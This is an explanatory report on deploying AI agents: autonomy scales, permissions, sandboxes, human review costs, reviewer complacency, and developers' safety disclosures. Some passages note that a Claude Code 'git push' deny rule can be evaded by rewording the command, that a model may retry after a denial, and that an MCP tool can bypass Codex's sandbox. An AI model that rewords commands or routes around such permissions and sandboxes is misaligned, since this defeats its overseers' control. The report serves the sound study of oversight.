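# How AI agents are deployed and operated: what links an agent's properties to its permissions, monitoring and human control

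## AI agents, their properties and the controls on them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, usually several in a row towards a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text. Tools let the model send the emails it drafts and place the trades it suggests. People use agents to write software, search the web, update business records and deal with customers. Because an agent can do damage without anyone acting on its advice, whoever runs one has to decide what it may do, who monitors it, and when decisions pass between the agent and a person.

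Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook included anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, a definition broad enough to cover a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four elements: autonomy, goal complexity, generality and "efficacy", the power to affect an environment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed agents, used a checklist instead of choosing among the definitions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defined an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act. Outsiders can apply this definition because they can see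 whether a system has tools and count its tool calls (requests to run a tool, such as a shell command or a file edit). But it doesn't specify how independently the system must work, so it includes both a chatbot with one modest tool and a program that runs unattended all night.

### The agent loop in a bug fix

An agent consists mainly of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the surrounding program that gives the model instructions, runs the tools and returns the results. Anthropic describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness in its coding agent.

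*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on permissions, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. When a response contains no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

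A developer might type "fix the failing tests in auth.ts and push the change", where auth.ts is a code file. Anthropic describes most of this task in its developer documentation. The model first makes a tool call to run the project's tests, and three fail. It makes more calls to read auth.ts and the matching test file, then edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three now pass.

Anthropic's version ends there, with a short closing message. Pushing the change takes two more calls to git, the program that tracks versions of the code. The first, a commit, records the change in the developer's own copy of the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. The second, a push, sends it to the shared copy on a server, where colleagues and automated systems can retrieve it.

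Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the second test run had failed, the loop would have repeated, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control. Some calls are also easier to reverse than others. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the harness saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad edit. No such copy exists for actions on remote systems, such as the push, which is the first step in the task to affect anything beyond the developer's machine.

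Sources define "turn" differently, so their "per turn" figures may not be comparable. Bolin uses the word for everything from the request to the closing message. In Anthropic's developer documentation, a turn is one pass through the loop, so its version of the bug fix takes four turns. Anthropic's usage study uses the longer sense, measuring a turn from when Claude starts working until it stops.

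### Five properties and where they come from

Five properties matter most for deployment.

| Property | Meaning | What mainly sets it | In the bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the agent works without human direction or approval in a given deployment | Configuration and the user's habits | Whether the developer approves each command or only reads the closing message |
| Goal complexity | How far the agent can break a high-level objective into steps and pursue them over time | The model, plus its memory | Getting from "fix the tests" to running, reading, editing and rerunning |
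| Action space | The set of things the agent can do | Tools and access rights | A shell, a file editor and a login for the shared repository |
| Generality | The range of tasks and environments the agent can handle | Model and tools together | Whether the same agent could also update a spreadsheet |
| Reliability | How often the agent gets a given task right | The model, and how easily the work can be checked | Whether the edit repairs the fault or merely makes the tests pass |

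The first three rows largely follow *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein treats autonomy and goal complexity as independent of an agent's tools. Autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, and goal complexity depends on the model, its memory and its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate the properties less sharply. They argue that access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity, and that better reasoning can raise autonomy because the agent gets past obstacles without help.

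The bug-fix example suggests that an agent's properties do not each depend on a single part. If the agent had no tool for running the tests, the model could not learn that its edit had failed, and a long plan would fail at the first mistake. Configuration also affects the action space. According to Anthropic, a rule in Claude Code that denies a whole tool removes that tool from what the model sees. Stein's assignments are a guide to where each property mostly comes from, but changing one part of an agent can easily change two properties.

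Action space also omits how much the environment matters, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include in efficacy. In their scheme, an agent with narrow powers over physical equipment ranks the same as one with comprehensive control of a simulation. Pushing code to a practice repository is the same action as pushing it to one that runs a hospital's booking system, but only the second can harm patients.

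Applying the definitions requires some rather arbitrary choices. Staufer and colleagues count an agent as having enough goal complexity if it can reliably make three tool calls from a high-level instruction. The bug-fixing agent meets this threshold before it edits anything. On generality, they exclude products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but include Claude Code because it can do general-purpose work through code.

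It is hard to judge an agent's reliability without knowing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Task length is a rough measure of goal complexity, and the success rate measures reliability. An agent that fails half the time on five-hour tasks may still be dependable on ten-minute ones, so an operator might reasonably supervise the two quite differently.

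### Whose property is autonomy?

Depending on how Claude Code is configured, a developer using it to fix auth.ts might have to approve every step that changes something, or none, even with the same model, tools and request. In Manual mode, as Anthropic describes it, the harness stops for the developer's consent before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In Auto mode, another model reviews these actions instead. Another mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments.

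Levels-based frameworks treat autonomy as a matter of design. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents by risk, traces these frameworks to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and to the levels of driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. To illustrate this, they imagine one agent, with a fixed model, toolset and environment, answering the same research request at five levels, from one where the user directs everything to one where the user can only watch. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Tools extend or restrict that capacity. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has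 high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

Anthropic's study describes autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design. Its evidence includes logs in which users let more actions run without approval as they gained experience with the product. Anthropic sells that product and argues in the same study against rules that would require approval of every action, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

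Despite their different definitions, neither camp thinks autonomy simply follows from a model's ability. They disagree over who determines it, and when. If designers do, an inspector can establish an agent's autonomy before release, and Feng and colleagues propose that third parties issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. If autonomy develops through use, a certificate misses much of it. Claude Code offers some support for both views. A developer can change modes mid-session with a keystroke, which no inspection of the design would predict. But Anthropic has also changed the starting mode. Its study, published in February 2026, described a default in which users approve each action by hand, whereas its current documentation gives auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. That design decision changed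 how much the agent does without approval for everyone who never changes the setting.

The most defensible reading is that an agent's design sets a range of autonomy and each deployment falls somewhere within it. A certificate could state the top of the range, but for a product that offers nearly every setting, the top is a poor guide to how any one developer works. The top of the range also does not mean full autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. At Feng and colleagues' highest level, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. Claude Code falls short of that level even with prompts switched off, because the developer using it can still interrupt and redirect it.

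### Permissions, monitoring and handoff

People control a running agent through permissions, monitoring and handoffs. Permissions determine what the agent may do. Monitoring means watching what it does, either live or afterwards. In a handoff, the agent passes a decision to a person, or a person passes one to the agent.

In the bug fix, the harness checks permissions after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. Anthropic's documentation gives a configuration that lets Claude Code make git commits without asking and blocks any command that begins with "git push". The agent can then fix the bug, test the fix and commit it, but the developer has to push it. The harness enforces the block, whereas a prompt instruction such as "do not push" would only influence what the model attempts.

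Anthropic points out that the rule matches the text of a command, so a push written in a slightly different form gets through. It also notes that after a denial the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The rule is therefore a poor barrier against repeated attempts, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a security boundary. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, does not depend on how the command is worded. However, Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, not tools that arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which programs called servers offer tools to agents. An agent that pushed the change through an MCP tool would bypass the sandbox.

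Monitoring continues throughout the task. The developer can watch the commands as they run, or read the session record, called a trace, that Claude Code saves on the machine. It holds every message, tool use and result. Other people see less. Colleagues see the commit once it reaches the shared repository. Anthropic, the model's provider, says it cannot reliably link the separate requests it receives from its customers' own agents into sessions. Monitoring stops a bad push only if somebody notices in time and has a way to step in.

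Stepping in is a handoff, which either the agent or the developer can start. The agent might find two plausible repairs and ask which one the developer wants. The developer might press Esc, which cancels the running tool call, or type a correction, which the model receives once the current calls finish. A preset limit can also stop the run. If the developer had capped the loop at two passes, the run would have ended before the edit.

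A permission prompt involves both permissions and human control, because a rule requires a person to decide and the prompt asks for that decision. Each can also occur without the other. An agent can ask a question that no rule requires, and a rule can block an action without notifying anyone. A single setting can change both. Auto mode replaces most prompts with the reviewing model's verdict, and it encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions.

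### The evidence and the question

Several kinds of evidence bear on how people use these controls, and each has limits. Theoretical work proposes which controls an agent should have. Developers' documents contain what companies choose to disclose; Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. Inspecting a product shows which settings exist but not who uses them. Public registries show which tools developers have built for agents and how often people download them, though Stein could not observe whether anyone then ran the tools. Usage logs record behaviour at scale, but they usually belong to the seller. Anthropic's logs cover only its own models, and the company used Claude to classify the data. Surveys and interviews can explain why people chose a set-up, but they depend on what people recall and admit. Experiments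 can isolate a cause in an artificial setting. Incident reports describe real failures in detail but do not record how often nothing went wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that an agent's properties should shape how it is run, with stronger oversight for more independent systems. Autonomy is a poor test of whether this happens, because it is partly a product of the controls themselves. An agent that runs without approvals is more autonomous by definition, so explaining its lack of permission prompts by its autonomy would be circular. The other four properties offer a fairer test. If they explain the controls, an agent that can push code or move money should face tighter permissions than one that can only read files, and two agents with the same abilities should be under similar supervision. If they do not, the controls must depend on something else, perhaps a product's default settings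 or how long its user has been working with it.

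## Theory: how an agent's properties should set its controls

Some theorists grade agents on scales and recommend more oversight for higher grades. Others assign a cost to a person's attention and calculate when review is worth that cost. Grades are easier to apply, but an operator can't tell from a grade how much checking is enough. The cost approach gives an answer in dollars or percentages, but it requires knowing how often the agent fails and how often a reviewer notices the failures.

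### Grading agents on four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5, on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation. At A.0 the system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. At A.2 it automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most of the work but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at A.5 it works without oversight. They argue that an agent that only executes a predefined workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need stricter safety verification and monitoring. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is robustly aligned, its effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are significantly limited.

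They grade efficacy, the power to affect an environment, by combining how much an agent can change with where it operates. An agent that can only observe its environment scores E.0 wherever it operates. One with comprehensive control scores E.3 in a simulation, E.4 if people have to carry out its decisions, and E.5 if it controls physical objects directly. Safeguards should rise with the score, so that operators don't overburden low-impact systems or leave high-impact ones with too little protection. Agents at E.5, such as controllers of critical infrastructure, warrant the most rigorous oversight.

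This scale fits software agents poorly. An agent that pushes code to a live service or transfers money is not in a simulation, needs no human intermediary and handles no physical object, so it fits none of the three environments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. Adding reversibility would distinguish a coding agent's local file edits from its pushes to a live service.

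Goal complexity ranges from agents that pursue a single goal directly (GC.1) to agents that generate their own goals and interpret vague objectives (GC.5). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect agents that combine goal complexity with generality to take over some human work, and expect this to bring new risks. The control this calls for is less obvious.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argues that an agent's generality makes live supervision necessary. Developers build agents to be flexible across uses, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing before release will therefore miss some failures, and someone has to judge the agent's actions while it runs. A narrow agent with a short list of possible actions needs less of this supervision because its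 operator can test most of what it might do.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues start from the user's role instead of the agent's abilities. Each of their five levels comes with different means of control.

| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | Control the whole workflow and approve anything the agent suggests |
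| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the plan and the output, and take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback, request changes and pause the work, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent acts alone unless it is blocked or reaches a specified risk | Respond when the agent asks |
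| 5. Observer | The agent acts alone | Watch, and switch it off in an emergency |

In one example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user chooses to do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. When the agent hits a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides to skip the article. At level 3, a user who wants to postpone the data analysis has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan.

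Feng and colleagues don't recommend any one of these versions, but they indicate where the lower levels are useful. Level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences or somebody has to be legally accountable. Level 2 suits tasks that the agent can't complete reliably, or that people want to keep practising. So although the level is a design choice, the agent's reliability and the consequences of failure are reasons to choose one level over another.

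Labels from different scales are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* includes a scale by Morris and colleagues, based on the agent's role, in which a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads.

Asking for more oversight of more autonomous agents also seems contradictory. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts the five levels, requires more rigorous governance controls at higher levels. Yet by definition the user has less control at each higher level, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that an agent gains autonomy only when direction and oversight become weaker or less frequent. The recommendation makes sense if the extra control comes from somewhere other than the user's step-by-step approval. An operator could test the agent more thoroughly before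 release, give it fewer access rights, confine it to a sandbox or have someone else monitor it.

### When a review pays

Suppose an agent proposes an action, and its operator has to decide whether a person should check it first. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, d the probability that the reviewer catches a wrong action, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the expected loss falls to (1 − d) × p × L, but the operator also pays c. The review therefore pays when:

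d × p × L > c

Suppose that 1 action in 500 is wrong (p = 0.002), a wrong action costs $5,000, and a review costs $1 of someone's time. The expected loss per action without a review is $10. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves an average of $9 per review, while one who catches 10% saves $1, so the operator only breaks even. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show whether real reviewers catch closer to 90% or 10% of errors.

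Most of an agent's properties affect some part of this formula. Reliability determines p, while action space and environment determine L. Generality makes p harder to estimate, because the agent will meet tasks nobody has tested it on. Autonomy is instead a result of the calculation, because the agent acts without approval wherever a review is not worthwhile.

However, d and c depend on the reviewer as well as the agent. Two operators running identical agents could reasonably choose different controls if one has an attentive expert as reviewer and the other has a tired generalist. Different supervision of similar agents therefore does not prove that an operator has ignored the agent's properties.

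The formula assumes that errors are independent and that catching an error avoids the whole loss. It considers only the average loss, so it is a poor guide for an operator who could not survive a single $5,000 mistake. It also leaves out the cost of refusing a good action. If a reviewer blocks 1% of good actions and each refusal costs $50 in delay, the average cost of a review rises by about 50 cents. That is enough to make the inattentive reviewer lose money, though the attentive one is still well worth having.

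Another assumption is that each review leaves the reviewer as alert as before. Imagine an agent that takes 100 actions a day, all with p = 0.002. Five could each cause a $5,000 loss, and the other 95 could each cause a $50 loss. Reviewing only the five serious actions with d = 0.9 reduces expected losses by $45 a day and costs $5. If the operator requires approval for all 100 and the reviewer's detection rate drops to 0.3 as a result, the reviews reduce expected losses by only about $18 a day and cost $100. Requiring approval for trivial actions wastes money and also weakens the checks on serious ones.

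### Errors over many steps

Goal complexity matters because agents with long plans have more opportunities to fail. If each step has a 1% chance of error and one error ruins the task, an agent completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time (0.99^10) and 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps without error 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step. This is one reason an operator might limit how many steps an agent takes before a person checks its work.

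Reviewing every step helps little if the reviewer is poor. Suppose the agent corrects every error that the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors (d = 0.9) cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step and raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to about 90%. A reviewer who catches 10% of errors (d = 0.1) does the same 100 reviews but raises the success rate to only about 40%.

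These figures are also illustrative, and real agents depart from them in both directions. An agent that reruns the tests after a bad edit can repair its own mistake, so one error need not ruin the task. But errors are often not independent. If the agent misunderstands the request at the start, most of its later steps may be wrong, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time could approve each as a sensible continuation of the last. For such errors, reviewing the plan before the agent starts may be more useful than reviewing any single action.

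### Choosing an oversight policy by experiment

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar calculation into a test that an organisation can run before deployment. The paper comes from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI. The paper's framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), assesses an agent together with its human reviewers.

Evaluators first run the agent on representative cases. They record whether each result was right and any warning signs visible at the time, such as low stated confidence. They then use some of the cases to search a set of oversight policies for the cheapest one that meets a reliability target. They can also limit risk, for example by capping the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which is useful when some failures are much more serious than others. Finally, they freeze the policy and test it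 on cases not used in the search. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The experiments covered 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In each case the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returned one of four verdicts and a confidence percentage. Verdicts above a confidence threshold went through, and the rest counted as sent to a human reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues chose the thresholds on 375 cases and tested them on the other 375, with a reliability target of 76%. They calculated reliability as:

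(share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

The experiments had no human reviewers. Instead, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the cases sent to reviewers would end with the right verdict. The table shows five of the 16 systems.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success rate that would qualify |
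|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, this ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. It affects how much supervision an agent needs, but neither Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions nor Feng and colleagues' levels capture it. An agent that is often wrong but less confident when it is wrong may need less human review than a more accurate one that is equally confident about everything.

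Two of the systems show how a policy can fail. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its estimated reliability just exceeded the target, but the lower bound of that estimate fell below it. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, so the available thresholds were too coarse to help. It met the target only by sending every case to a human, which Chatrath and colleagues do not count as deployment.

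The share of cases that need review depends heavily on how often reviewers are assumed to be right. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis over 31 reliability targets, giving 496 policies. When they lowered the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76%, and 311 of the policies sent every case to a human. A 90% success rate is also demanding, because reviewers see the cases about which the agent is least confident. If half of the agent's verdicts on those cases are wrong, reviewers would have to correct at least 80% of the errors to reach 90%.

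The amount of review also depends on how success is defined. About 22% of runs had a serious defect in how the agent reached its verdict, though some of those verdicts were correct. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, average review rose to 70%, and the gap between the two similar systems narrowed, with Sonnet 5 at 41.6% and GPT-5.4 at 46.9%.

These results may not carry over to agents that act during a task. A clinical verdict has no effect until somebody accepts it, so a reviewer at the end can still prevent harm, whereas a coding agent may already have pushed its change by then. Chatrath and colleagues extend the mathematics to interventions during a task, but testing intervention policies requires rerunning or simulating the agent under each one, and they leave large-scale tests to future work. Their experiments also did not test the optional risk limit.

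### Does a reliable agent make a worse overseer?

If an agent performs well for several months, an operator following a policy called graduated autonomy would relax approval requirements and reserve human decisions for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. The review-cost formula supports this as long as the reviewer's ability stays constant. If p falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves an average of 90 cents on a $5,000 action, which no longer covers the cost of the $1 review.

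An older argument casts doubt on that condition. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as an automated system becomes more capable, its operator's skills and awareness decline, leaving the operator poorly prepared to intervene when intervention matters most. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents.

They describe several causes. Users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's work, and repeated approval requests lead them to stop paying close attention. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Over time, people who delegate a task get less practice at it and lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

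Training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as evidence of success, a tired user who approves a fluent explanation without checking it rewards the system. Further training may then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage users to check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

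In the formula, their argument means that d falls as p falls. Suppose the agent becomes ten times more reliable, with p dropping from 0.002 to 0.0002, while the reviewer's detection rate drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The expected loss that gets past the reviewer falls only from $1 to 90 cents per action, so the reviewer's decline cancels nearly all of the agent's improvement. An operator might reasonably drop the review for these actions, since it costs $1 and now saves only 10 cents. The rare, very costly actions that graduated autonomy leaves to a person are still worth reviewing. If L is $500,000, even the poor reviewer saves $10 for $1, but $90 of expected loss still gets through.

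A reviewer who becomes worse at catching errors can also make an agent seem more reliable than it is. With p fixed at 0.002, a reviewer with d = 0.9 catches 1.8 errors per 1,000 actions, and one with d = 0.1 catches 0.2. An operator who counts only caught errors would see the error rate fall ninefold, even though the agent hasn't changed. Relaxing approvals on that evidence would be a mistake, so graduated autonomy needs a measure of reliability that doesn't depend on the reviewers.

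The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues don't want people to approve every action either. They recommend limits within which the agent can act freely, batched reviews of related actions, and automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgement. They would also help reviewers maintain their ability through measures such as breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and recording their own view before they see the agent's. The disagreement is about whether people who review less will still be good at it.

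One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. The difference from search engines is real, but the claim that people won't keep up is a prediction, and people may learn which of an agent's actions deserve attention.

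Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they argue that explanations help only people who still have the skill and attention to examine them, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Better tools also can't fix a workplace that rewards employees for approving quickly.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers align AI systems more closely with what people want. The paper replies that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. It also questions whether training on users' preferences can achieve this alignment, since users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output, which discourages checking.

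Their position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about chatbots and older kinds of automation. The research they cite on coding agents shows reviewers taking shortcuts. That is weaker evidence than a study showing that the same people catch fewer errors after months of working with an agent.

Such a study would have to measure the agent and the reviewer separately. Auditors could estimate p by checking a random sample of actions. An operator could estimate d by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, a method that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The results would favour graduated autonomy if reviewers caught at least as large a share of planted errors after the operator cut the number of approvals. They would favour the irony of automation if detection fell as the agent became more reliable, or if long-term users were worse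 at taking over than people who regularly did the task themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less often. These simpler signs are harder to interpret, because they could mean either that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that the agent has improved and reviewers have learned where to look. Planted errors can distinguish these explanations, although reviewers who know about them may be more careful than usual. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

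## Documents and code: what developers disclose about deployed agents

Outsiders can start checking whether developers follow any of this theory by reading what they publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026 and revised in May, collects this material for 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. It has 45 fields of information on each agent, such as which actions require approval and whether anyone outside the company has tested it. Seven of the authors filled in the fields from public documents, websites and demos, without testing the agents, and a second annotator reviewed every entry.

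### Choosing the 30 agents

Searches with AI research tools found 95 candidates for the Index. To be included, an agent had to meet four agency criteria, three of which can be checked fairly concretely.

| Criterion | What the agent must do | How annotators checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make consequential decisions without continuous user input | Reaches at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where user and agent share the planning and the work |
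| Goal complexity | Pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into steps | Reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Change its environment, not merely converse | Has write access to a computer and can choose its tools |
| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks | No set threshold, but a single narrow function is not enough |

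The product also had to be public, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. Finally, it had to be prominent, for example by attracting 10,000 searches or coming from a developer worth at least $1 billion.

These criteria limit the Index to products that can change things on a computer and have at least moderate autonomy, so it can't show whether developers put lighter controls on weaker agents, such as those that can only read files.

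### Autonomy by type of product

Staufer and colleagues rated each product on the same five levels, with level 5 the most autonomous.

| Type of product | Number | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat agents, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once deployed |

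Chat agents score low because many of them carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Comet keeps going until the task is finished, and the user can't easily redirect it while it works. But these ranges are only typical. Perplexity's ordinary chat product is at level 2 and its Deep Research mode is at level 5. A chart in the paper by Staufer and colleagues also puts ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, at levels 2 to 4, below their typical range for browser agents.

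The two ratings for enterprise agents differ because they describe different activities. During design, an employee decides the agent's triggers, actions and guardrails, usually on a visual canvas. After deployment, an event such as a new email or a database change starts the agent, and nobody has to be present while it works. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build agents for business tasks, is rated at levels 1 to 3 during design and level 5 when events trigger its agents. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

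The model and tools can stay the same between the two stages, but people decide at a different time, setting rules in advance for a whole class of cases instead of judging each action as it comes up. The annotators also rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure, so the higher range describes what these platforms allow. Many customers may choose a more cautious setup.

### Approvals, monitoring and emergency stops

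The Index counts the controls that developers describe publicly. The categories overlap and leave some agents out, so the rows don't add up to 30.

| Control | What developers describe | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands | 3 |
| Approval | Browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments | 4 |
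| Monitoring | A "watch mode" lets the user follow critical actions live | 5 |
| Monitoring | The user sees detailed actions along with the model's reasoning | 10 |
| Monitoring | The user sees summarised reasoning without detailed tool calls | 6 |
| Monitoring | The product offers no usage statistics, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| Stopping | The user can pause or stop the agent | 20 |
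| Stopping | The agent runs autonomously and has no documented stop option | 4 |

The four agents without a documented stop option are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms only let operators stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so an operator worried about one run has to interrupt work that may be going well. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

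Some of what developers disclose fits the theory that an agent's action space should determine its permissions. Command-line agents can run shell commands, and several ask before doing so. Most of the nine agents with a documented sandbox or similar isolation are command-line or browser agents. Enterprise agents tend to have narrower action spaces, with actions such as updating customer records.

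But ChatGPT Agent and Comet have different controls even though both can operate websites for a user. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Staufer and colleagues describe Comet as proceeding without such approvals, and they found no documented sandbox for it. This suggests that action space alone doesn't determine an agent's controls, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of products, compared mostly through documents.

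It is also hard for website owners to monitor agents. For 21 of the 30 agents, the annotators found no documented practice of telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents identify themselves to websites in ways that resemble a person's browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from.

### Do more autonomous agents disclose more?

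Eight fields in the Index concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across 30 agents. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no public information on third-party testing for 23 agents.

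Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are formal reports on a system's safety and evaluations. Most other developers relied on documents about the underlying model or published no evaluation. Tests of a model alone can miss failures that come from an agent's tools, memory or planning.

Even the figure of four depends on what counts as a report about the agent. Claude Code's entry cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent. A case study in the same paper counts only two dedicated system cards, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

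Staufer told reporters that new agents were much more autonomous but came without more safety information, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026). The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page supports this. Developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", a low rate for the agents that most need testing. However, they disclose none for the less autonomous agents in the Index, so on this measure they disclose more about the most autonomous agents than about the rest.

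The comparison by product type gives the opposite result. Chat agents, the least autonomous group, lack information in 44% of their safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise agents. Small changes in the data can reverse the order of the last two. In February, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 64% for browser agents and 63% for enterprise agents, so browser agents ranked worst until the figures were revised. The Index includes only five browser agents, so a single field changes their figure by 2.5 percentage points.

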